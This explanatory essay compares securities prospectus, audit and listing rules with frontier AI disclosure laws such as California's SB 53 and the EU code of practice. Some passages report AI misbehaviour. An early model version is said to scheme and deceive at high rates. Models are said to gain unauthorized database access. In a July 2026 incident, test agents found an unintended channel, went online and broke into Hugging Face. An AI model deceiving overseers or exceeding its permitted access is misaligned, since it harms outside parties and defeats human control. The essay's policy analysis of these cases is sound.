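# Prospectus and audit rules as a model for disclosure by frontier AI developers before release

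## What a company must disclose before it sells shares to the public

Securities law in the United States, as in most countries with a stock market, requires a company (the "issuer") to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus describes the company's business, finances and risks. An independent auditor must also examine the company's accounts. If the shares are to trade on an exchange, the company must meet listing rules, which set minimums for things such as the number of shareholders and the value of the shares that outsiders hold.

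Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models above a computing threshold set by law, usually 10^26 operations. State laws in the US now require them to publish safety information when they release a model, and some people who want stronger rules have looked to the prospectus and the audit for a template. The template fits imperfectly because an investor who dislikes what she reads in a prospectus can keep her money, whereas a dangerous model can injure people who never chose to use it. How much of the template still applies depends on what each part does. This section begins with the American public offering because it is the most heavily documented version.

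### From filing to sale

Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, after the 1929 crash. Section 5 makes it illegal to sell securities to the public until the issuer has registered the offering with the federal government, unless an exemption applies. The usual exemption covers private sales to institutions and wealthy individuals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has administered the Act since 1934.

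Before it files a registration statement, the company may not offer its shares, though it may privately gauge interest among large institutional investors. Its lawyers, accountants and bankers spend the months before filing writing the statement, on a form called the S-1. The prospectus makes up most of it, and the rest is exhibits such as major contracts. Most companies send the SEC a confidential draft first. They must then make the filing public at least 15 days before they start the roadshow, the series of meetings where management pitches the shares to investors.

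Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance read the draft and reply, usually within about a month, with a letter of numbered comments. They might ask the company to explain when it books revenue from a certain kind of contract, support a claim that it leads its market, or move an awkward fact from the back of the document to the summary. The company answers each comment and files an amended version. This often takes several rounds, and the SEC later publishes the comments and the replies. Once the company has filed publicly, it may offer shares using a preliminary prospectus, but it may not yet take anyone's money.

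When the SEC's staff have no more comments, the company asks the agency to declare the registration statement effective at a particular hour. The company and its bankers then fix the price, typically that same evening, and sell the shares. Trading opens the next morning. Every buyer is entitled to the final prospectus.

The SEC's declaration that a registration statement is effective is legally weaker than a licence, because under section 8 of the Securities Act the statement takes effect automatically on the twentieth day after filing. Companies usually prevent this by including a clause called a delaying amendment, because they don't want to sell shares on a document that SEC staff are still questioning. During the federal shutdown of October 2025, when most of those staff were at home, several companies, including the travel-software firm Navan, left the clause out and went public when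 the twenty days ran out. The SEC has since proposed making delaying amendments automatic, according to a summary of the 2026 offering reforms by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The SEC can still issue an order blocking or suspending an offering if the registration statement is incomplete or misleading.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cannot block an offering because the investment is a bad one. Its staff check whether the disclosure is adequate and take no official view on whether the shares are worth the price. A company with no revenue, no finished product and heavy debts may sell shares to the public as long as its prospectus makes all of that plain. Every prospectus must state on its cover that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities, and it is a crime to tell a buyer otherwise. This approach is called disclosure regulation, and it lets a seller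 sell once it has told the truth about the product. Under the alternative, merit regulation, an authority must first judge the product good or safe enough. Some US states have applied merit regulation to securities too.

### What goes into the prospectus

An SEC rulebook called Regulation S-K sets the contents. An S-1 prospectus for a first offering has to cover:

- the business itself, including products, customers, competitors and dependence on particular suppliers or patents;
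- risk factors, meaning the things that make the shares a speculative purchase;
- what the company will do with the money;
- management's own discussion of the financial results, with known trends that could change them;
- directors and executives, what the company pays them, and any deals between them and the company;
- the largest shareholders and how much voting power they hold;
- significant lawsuits;
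- the terms of the shares and the bankers' fees;
- the financial statements, with the auditor's report.

The standard rule requires audited income and cash-flow statements for three years and audited balance sheets for the last two year-ends. If too much time has passed since the last year-end, the company adds unaudited figures for the months in between. An "emerging growth company" needs only two years of audited statements. Congress created this category in 2012, and it now includes most businesses with annual revenue under $1.235 billion when they go public. A "smaller reporting company", which qualifies mainly by the low value of its publicly held shares, also needs only two years. Most first-time issuers fall into one group or the other, so two years is the most common requirement.

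The lighter rule may soon apply to more companies. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), proposed in May of that year, would sort companies that report to the agency into two main categories and extend several existing concessions to more of them. According to *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*, a client memo from the law firm Cahill, the comment periods had closed and the SEC had not yet issued final rules, though the firm expected it to adopt them promptly. The existing requirements stand until it does.

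Besides the specific items, the issuer must disclose any further material information needed to keep the required statements from misleading readers, because no rulebook can list every fact that might matter about every business. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Court rejected a lower standard, that an investor "might" consider the fact important, because it feared that anxious managers would overwhelm readers with trivial information.

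That definition works well enough for events that have already happened, but the Court added a method for uncertain ones in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied merger talks while it was holding them, and shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A merger transforms a small company, so even talks with a modest chance of success could be material. Neither the definition nor the method sets a numerical threshold. Accountants often treat an error below 5% of profit as too small to matter, but the SEC's staff warned in 1999 that they could not rely on that figure alone, since a small misstatement may turn a loss into a reported profit or hide an illegal payment.

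### Who vouches for what

A company writes its own prospectus and has an incentive to present itself favorably. Securities law addresses this partly by making people liable for false statements and partly by requiring outside professionals to put their names to the offering. These professionals are usually called gatekeepers, meaning that the offering cannot go ahead without their consent.

In a short, standard opinion, the auditor states that the company's financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects" its financial position and results under a named set of accounting rules, in the US normally generally accepted accounting principles. To reach that opinion, the audit firm tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and challenges management's estimates. It aims for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts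 contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The SEC will not accept a registration statement if the auditor has qualified its opinion or declined to give one, and the auditor must consent in writing to the use of its report.

An auditor's report covers only the financial statements, not the descriptive sections of the prospectus. The auditor expresses no opinion on whether the company's strategy is sensible, its products work or its shares are cheap. The offering can proceed even if the auditor adds a paragraph expressing substantial doubt that the company will survive the next year.

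Underwriters check more of the prospectus than the auditor does, but less formally. They are the investment banks that run the sale, and they usually buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors. First, they investigate the whole prospectus. They question management, read the contracts, call customers, and collect letters of comfort from the lawyers and the auditor. They don't publish an opinion. Instead, investors are assured by the fact that the underwriters put their names on the cover, risk their own money for a few hours or days, and can be sued if the prospectus turns out to be false.

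London and Hong Kong add a third figure, the sponsor, usually an investment bank that the regulator has approved or licensed for the job. The *UK Listing Rules sourcebook*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, has a chapter on when an issuer must appoint one. A London sponsor assures the regulator that, after due and careful enquiry, it reasonably believes the company meets the listing rules and the directors have procedures to keep meeting them. A Hong Kong sponsor goes further and declares to the exchange that it has reasonable grounds to believe the information in the prospectus is true and complete in all material respects. New York has no direct equivalent. The underwriter there does most of these checks but makes no declaration to anyone.

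Hong Kong has recently put more weight on reputation. If the exchange returns an application as unfit for review, it now publishes its reasons and the names and roles of the professionals who worked on the application, including the sponsor, lawyers, reporting accountants and industry consultants. Charltons' *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026* (2026) reports that the exchange changed the rule's wording to describe these firms as "involved in" the application instead of "responsible for" it.

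### Exchange thresholds in New York

Registering with the SEC allows a company to sell shares to the public but does not entitle it to a listing on an exchange. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) set their own listing conditions, under rules the SEC must approve. The most important condition concerns the public float, which is the shares that ordinary outside investors hold and can freely trade. The exchanges also require a minimum number of "round-lot holders", shareholders with at least 100 shares each. The main figures for a company making its first public offering are below, with those for London and Hong Kong for comparison.

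| Market | Minimum float | Minimum holders | Earnings, size or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Capital Market | $15 million; 1 million shares | 300 round-lot | $750,000 net income, or an equity or market-value test |
| Nasdaq Global Market | $15–20 million, depending on the test; 1.1 million shares | 400 round-lot | $1 million pre-tax income, or an equity, market-value or assets-and-revenue test |
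| NYSE | $40 million; 1.1 million shares | 400 round-lot | $10 million pre-tax income over three years, or $200 million market value |
| London (commercial companies) | 10% of the class | None | £30 million market value |
| Hong Kong Main Board | 10–25% of the class, depending on its value | 300 | Three-year trading record plus a profit, cash-flow or revenue test |

All three New York markets in the table also require a share price of at least $4, which keeps out very cheap stocks that a manipulator can move with little money. The NYSE's earnings test also requires a profit in each of the three years, including at least $2 million in each of the last two (NYSE, 2025). A company that fails this test can qualify on market value alone. The market-value routes exist for companies that investors value highly but that have yet to make a profit.

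Nasdaq's $15 million figure is new. Profitable companies could previously list with a float of $5 million on the Capital Market or $8 million on the Global Market, while other applicants needed $15 million or more. In March 2025 Nasdaq began requiring companies going public to reach the minimum with shares sold in the offering itself, no longer counting existing holders' shares registered for resale. Applicants responded by moving to the net-income test, which had the lowest minimum. Nasdaq (2025) reported that fewer than a third of Capital Market listings used that test before the change and nearly three quarters used it afterwards.

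Those small floats traded badly. In November 2022 Nasdaq had already warned of extreme price spikes in some newly listed small companies, followed by equally steep falls, and reminded underwriters of their role as gatekeepers. It now concluded that a modest profit did not justify accepting so thin a market, and raised both discounted figures to $15 million. The SEC (2025) approved the change in December 2025, reasoning that listing standards help ensure enough float, investors and trading interest for a deep and liquid market, and that investors have expectations of any exchange-listed security. The new minimum took effect on 17 January 2026. The episode is a warning for anyone considering thresholds elsewhere, because applicants will find the weakest of several tests, and here they did so within months.

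An exchange can refuse to list a company that meets its numerical thresholds. NYSE's *Initial Listings* page, which still carried the same thresholds in 2026, reserves "broad discretion" to the exchange and describes a confidential eligibility review that comes before the formal application. Nasdaq can now refuse companies on new qualitative grounds. Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley, advised applicants to consider their location, their significant owners, their managers' experience and their advisers' backgrounds. A company that Nasdaq rejects has seven calendar days to request a hearing.

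### London and Hong Kong

To list in London, a company must have at least 10% of its shares in public hands (its float) by the time of admission, under the FCA's *UKLR 5.5 Shares in public hands*. The FCA lowered the minimum from 25% to attract more business to London, according to the title of Compliance Monitor's *Listing changes begin as FCA seeks to attract more business to London*. Since June 2026, a 10% float has also been enough for foreign companies as well as British ones to enter the FTSE UK series, the main British share indices, according to Jacobs, in *Capital markets minimum free float requirement aligned for FTSE UK Index Series*.

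The definition of "public" matters as much as the percentage. London excludes directors and people connected with them, anyone with a contractual right to nominate a director, and any person or group with 5% or more of the class. The American exchanges set that last threshold at 10%, so a fund with a 7% stake counts as public in New York but usually not in London. Nasdaq is stricter about lock-ups, the agreements by which holders promise not to sell for a time after the offering. It excludes shares under any resale restriction, while London excludes them only if the lock-up runs for more than 180 days, counted from the day the holder enters into it.

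Britain has also loosened its requirements for a company's history. An applicant for the main category once had to show a three-year record of earning revenue, but the FCA abolished that condition in July 2024. A prospectus must still include three years of audited accounts if the company has existed that long. The FCA also kept the minimum size, which is £30 million according to *UK equity capital markets* by Currie, Wilkinson and Tyler.

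Hong Kong still requires a trading record. PwC (2025) summarised the main requirement as at least three financial years of trading under substantially the same management, together with one of three financial tests. The profit test requires HK$35 million in the latest year, HK$45 million over the two years before it, and a market value of at least HK$500 million. BDO's *Gateway to Hong Kong Listings* (2026) lists mineral companies, biotech companies and newly formed "project" companies among the exceptions to the three-year requirement. HKEX's *Chapter 8*, the exchange's basic listing rules, also allows a shorter record for a company that qualifies on market value and revenue, if its directors and managers have at least three years' experience in the industry.

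The Hong Kong float rule changed on 4 August 2025. Before then a company worth up to HK$10 billion needed 25% of its shares in public hands, and the exchange could accept 15% to 25% from larger ones. Some very large applicants still asked for waivers, because 15% of an enormous company is a great many shares to place. The replacement, as Howse Williams' *Consultation Conclusions on the Proposals to Optimise IPO Price Discovery* explains it, has three bands for an ordinary issuer:

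- up to HK$6 billion in market value, the float must be 25%;
- above HK$6 billion and up to HK$30 billion, it must be 15% or the percentage worth HK$1.5 billion, whichever is higher;
- above HK$30 billion, it must be 10% or the percentage worth HK$4.5 billion, whichever is higher.

HKEX (2025), the exchange's parent company, announced a second test at the same time. Some publicly held shares may belong to cornerstone investors, who agree to buy before the offering opens and must then hold for six months. The shares free of such restrictions must either make up at least 10% of the class and be worth at least HK$50 million, or be worth at least HK$600 million. The test is meant to make the price harder to manipulate in the first weeks of trading.

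### One company through the tests

An invented company, Alder, will have 100 million shares after its offering. Its founders, who are also its directors, keep 80 million. Alder sells the other 20 million to the public at $10 each. None of the shares sold are under a lock-up, and no buyer takes as much as 5% of the company. At that price, the whole company is worth $1 billion and the public float is worth $200 million, or 20% of the total.

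Alder would easily qualify to list in New York. Its float of $200 million is more than thirteen times Nasdaq's minimum of $15 million and five times the NYSE's $40 million, and its 20 million shares exceed the NYSE's minimum of 1.1 million. The number of holders depends on how the underwriters distribute the shares, but 400 investors with 100 shares each would hold only 40,000 of them. At a market value of $1 billion, Alder need not have made a profit. It could fail on Nasdaq only if the offering itself were very small. For example, if earlier investors already owned 18.6 million of the 20 million shares, Alder would be selling 1.4 million new ones for $14 million, and the rule of March 2025 would stop it from counting the rest toward the $15 million minimum.

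London asks for 10%, and Alder has 20%. The founders could have kept another 10 million shares and still passed.

In Hong Kong, at HK$7.8 to the dollar, Alder is worth HK$7.8 billion, which puts it in the middle band. It must float the higher of 15% of its shares or HK$1.5 billion worth, which is about 19.2%, so it meets the requirement by less than one percentage point. If the offer price fell below about $9.62, the same 20 million shares would be worth less than HK$1.5 billion and Alder would fail. Under the pre-2025 rule, it would have needed 25% and failed even at $10, unless the founders had sold another 5 million shares. Alder must also satisfy the trading-record rule, however large its float. A two-year-old company with no profits could list in New York or London, but in Hong Kong it would need substantial revenue and experienced managers, or a place in one of the special categories.

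Each of these tests protects the people who trade the shares. The float requirement ensures that enough stock is in circulation for people to trade at a sensible price, and the minimum number of holders keeps that stock from being concentrated among a few investors. Earnings and market-value tests select businesses substantial enough to support regular trading, and a trading record gives investors some history to judge.

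Suppose Alder makes a pesticide that seeps into wells. None of the figures above would change. A float threshold secures a liquid market and doesn't test whether a product is safe. The NYSE's discretion to refuse a listing probably wouldn't help either, since the qualities it names are suitability for auction trading and healthy financial liquidity. Alder would have to disclose the contamination in the prospectus if a reasonable investor would consider it important, as one probably would once lawsuits or a ban looked likely. The families who drink the water could read the prospectus too, but they aren't buying shares, and turning down the offer wouldn't make their water any safer.

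## What frontier AI developers must disclose before they release a model

A prospectus is written for investors, not for people like the families whose wells Alder's pesticide reached. The state laws on frontier AI address harm to such people. They define the risks a developer must report in terms of deaths, injuries and damaged property, and California's statute adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

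California enacted the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly known as SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its wording in the RAISE Act and SB 315, which take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice covers similar topics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

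### Which developers and which risks

The three state laws apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the safety duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

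Where securities law has materiality, these laws have "catastrophic risk". The enacted California text, which an archive of AI legislation reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
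- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. The Supreme Court declined to set a numerical threshold for materiality, but this test has two, which makes it easier to apply than materiality but much narrower. It would not cover a model that helped a poisoner kill 40 people, or one that cheated a million people out of $500 each in separate incidents.

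### The safety framework

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and then follow it. The framework describes how the developer:

- takes account of national and international standards and of industry practice;
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them;
- applies safeguards when one has;
- reviews those tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
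- brings in outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updates the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new report;
- protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to serious safety incidents;
- makes sure its own staff carry all this out;
- manages the risks of its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

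The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. New York requires the description to be "in detail", a phrase that is not in California's text.

No state official approves a framework, and the statute itself sets no capability threshold or minimum safeguard. But the framework is binding, and a large developer that breaks it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An issuer that honestly describes its plans in a prospectus, by contrast, may change them later. The drawback of binding frameworks is that a cautious company lawyer will prefer vague promises, which are harder to break.

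### The transparency report

The transparency report is the closest equivalent to a prospectus. A developer must publish it on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. In it, every frontier developer must give its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Of these items, only the restrictions might concern safety.

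A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to comply with its framework. It may put all of this in a system card, the technical report that leading developers published with new models before any law required one.

Before the roadshow for a share offering, the SEC comments on the company's filing, and the filing is public for 15 days. SB 53, by contrast, sets no waiting period and doesn't require any official to review a draft, so the attorney general may learn the test results only when the first users do.

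"Release" here means making a model available for others to use. It doesn't include internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of a model, or giving the model to outside testers. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, observes that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

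A developer may redact the published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. By contrast, an American securities issuer may redact a contract that it files as an exhibit only where the redacted parts aren't material. An AI developer's trade secrets may include details of a test that a reader would need to judge the result.

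SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It imposes no general duty on developers to disclose other material facts a reader would need.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new version is close to California's SB 53. It replaced a computing test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

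Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), confidential reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Narayan suggests that New York could share them with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable and makes large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither of the other states requires this yearly outside audit.

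Law firms give different start dates for the Illinois law. Cooley gives January 2028 for the whole law, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives January 2027. The statute postpones the framework and the audit to 2028 but sets no later date for the transparency report, so the report appears to be due from 2027. The difference matters little in practice, because California already requires one from the same companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard for that reason.

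Both newer laws add a filing that California lacks. Large developers must file an ownership disclosure statement with the state and renew it every year and whenever it materially changes. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current statement on file and has paid the fee. Of all the state duties, this is the closest to the registration requirement in section 5 of the Securities Act. But the Illinois filing registers the company rather than each model, so a company with a current statement can release any number of models without filing another.

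*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument for letting developers draft their own frameworks, but a weaker one against a standard format for reporting results, which would let readers compare different companies' models even as the tests changed.

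### The model report in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that gives companies a recognized way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the Act by other means. From August 2026, the Commission can fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

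Signatories write a safety framework, much as in California, and a separate model report for each model. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgment. It includes the safety test results, with random samples of the model's outputs from those tests, and any reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for having used none. It also describes how the developer intends the model to behave. Alan Chan examines this commitment in GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

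The developer sends this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the European market. The AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The office gets the unredacted text unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore see far more than the public in California does, while the European public may see less. In a share offering, by contrast, the regulator and the public read almost the same document.

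| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit, January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most safety duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
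| Release document due | At or before release | Same | Same | By EU market launch, with a possible short extension |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | None for the AI Office except under national security law; sensitive material in the public summary |
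| Serious incidents reported within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Suppose a large developer starts using a new model internally in January 2027 and releases it worldwide on 1 March. It sends state agencies in California, New York and Illinois a confidential quarterly summary of any assessment it makes of the risks from internal use. By 1 March, it publishes a transparency report and gives the AI Office a model report or an interim version. If it learns on 10 March of an incident that meets the statutory definition, it must tell New York and Illinois by 13 March and California by 25 March. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require it to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

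### What a reader learns from a system card

A good system card contains more than these laws require. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. In one test it describes, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some with only the internet. Those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards and released Opus 4 with them.

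The same card described outside testing by Apollo Research, an independent group that examined an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version. A prospectus would be very unlikely to include an underwriter's doubts about the offering. But Anthropic chose the tests, the testers and the extracts, and no rule then required it to publish any of this. Even now, a developer can satisfy the state laws' requirements on outside testing by truthfully reporting that no outsiders took part.

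OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its long-standing internal rules, the Preparedness Framework. The rating means that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own, so readers learn something important and unflattering from it.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework committed the company to assess each new model for cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three in each category. The EU code names the same four risks. The system cards for Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 contain neither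 these tiers nor sections matching the categories. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, counts at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026.

OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work and the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This defense is reasonable for cyber offense, since readers arguably learn more from a "critical" rating than from a tier number. The defense is weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project.

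If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under its governance framework, then under the statute its transparency report should summarize the assessment and give the result. If it didn't assess this risk, it seems to have departed from its own framework. Only California's attorney general can take the matter to court. An outside group noticed the omission after the model was in use. In a share offering, SEC staff would probably have noticed a missing section and asked for it before the sale.

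### The prospectus and its AI counterparts

Most parts of a prospectus have some equivalent in the AI rules, but the equivalents for parts involving anyone outside the company are the least developed.

| Prospectus element | AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Business description | Release date, languages, outputs, intended uses and restrictions; ownership statement in New York and Illinois | Exists |
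| Risk factors | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, from large developers only | Partial |
| Audited history | No outsider has to verify a model's past test results or incident record | Missing |
| Expert consents | The developer states how far outside evaluators took part; the EU's AI Office receives available evaluators' reports | Partial |
| Signed responsibility | No named officer has to sign the transparency report; the company is liable for false statements | Missing |
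| Later updates | New report for a substantially modified model; revised framework within 30 days; confidential incident reports | Partial |

The AI documents are in one respect better than a prospectus on risk, because a large AI developer must summarize its risk assessments and give the results. The risk factors in a prospectus tend to be long lists of things that might go wrong, which lawyers write with future lawsuits in mind, and they seldom include measurements. The AI documents' coverage is narrower, though, because developers may limit it to catastrophic risks, while a prospectus must cover any important danger to the investment.

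Even Illinois does not require an audited history, although an auditor there will check whether the developer complied with the statute. An early draft of SB 53 would have required annual compliance audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

Securities law requires written consent from the auditor and from any other expert whose opinion appears in a registration statement, so an expert who thinks the company has misrepresented their work can delay the sale by withholding consent. The state AI laws give outside evaluators no such power. A developer can summarize an evaluator's findings in a sentence, and the evaluator can only object publicly, if its contract allows that.

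The chief executive, the senior finance and accounting officers and a majority of the board sign a registration statement, which gives each of them a personal reason to check that it is true. No one has to sign a transparency report. This would be the easiest gap to close, because requiring signatures doesn't depend on a new profession or an agreed method of testing.

### The first year of SB 53

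*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed SB 53 a year after it passed. By then, it found, models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, risks that had once been hypothetical. The study describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. The law trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government then verifies their claims, so that legislators can write later rules with better information.

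They also concluded that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better assurance that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and a plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They list several choices facing the state, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Several contributors have since taken jobs at organizations with a stake in these choices. One is now at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

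The study's title includes the word "verify", but verification is more an aim of the statute than a power it grants. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The dispute over OpenAI's missing tiers followed that pattern. The law protects employees who report violations, so the information may still come out, but nobody has a routine duty to look for it.

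A hack by AI agents in July 2026 tested the rules on incident reporting. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 didn't cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake.

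The gap is in the definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. Breaking into another company's computers is not one of the categories. New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of reported incidents with the names removed, and the first summary need not include the attack on Hugging Face.

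## The case for applying securities disclosure rules to AI companies

California's legislators wrote a new definition of a reportable incident for SB 53, but it did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Some researchers would rather rely on securities law, which already has a federal regulator, a general test of what companies must disclose, and about ninety years of court decisions. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for doing so. Ilan Strauss, an economist, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, lead the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit.

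Some advocates of securities-style disclosure for AI companies regard AI as an ordinary commercial technology, like railways or electricity, whose harms come mainly from companies racing to win customers. They compare it to social media, which began as a way to keep in touch with friends and became a product designed to hold people's attention once it had to make money. If the pursuit of profit causes the harm, investors have some power to limit it, provided they know what the company is doing. A company that reveals weak controls should have to pay more to raise money. Insurers, auditors and plaintiffs' lawyers can also use what it discloses.

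### What companies would have to report

The plan has five parts:

- The SEC would issue guidance on which AI matters are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.
- Public companies would report material AI incidents within days, under a new item on Form 8-K.
- Their annual reports, on Form 10-K, would gain a permanent section on AI.
- The SEC would keep prosecuting "AI-washing", which is exaggerating what a company's AI can do or how much it uses AI.
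- Congress and the SEC would close the exemptions that let very large companies stay private.

The guidance would come first because it is the easiest to produce, since SEC staff can issue it without a formal rule. It isn't binding, but companies tend to follow it. Strauss and colleagues want it to give plain examples of material incidents, such as a systematic model failure, a major outage, an error that forces a company to compensate many customers, or the sudden loss of another company's model on which a product depends. They also list warning signs that should prompt a company's lawyers to consider a filing. Some of these directly concern safety, such as a jump in the rate of harmful outputs or a change to a model's guardrails.

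In the annual section, a company would explain where it uses AI, who is responsible for it at board level, how it tests and monitors its systems, and which outside suppliers are essential. Machine-readable tags would let analysts compare answers across companies.

### How the cybersecurity rule works

The model for the incident report is a rule on cyberattacks that the SEC adopted in July 2023. Public companies already used Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require a filing. The rule added Item 1.05, which requires a company to report a cyberattack that it judges to be material.

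The company then has four business days to file, counted from when it decides that the attack is material rather than from when it discovers the attack. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". Suppose a company finds an intruder in its network on Monday 2 March 2026. Its investigators work out what the intruder took, and on Thursday 12 March its executives conclude that the theft is material. The report is due on Wednesday 18 March, sixteen days after the discovery. Under the state AI laws, the reporting period begins when the developer learns of the incident, which leaves less time for deliberation.

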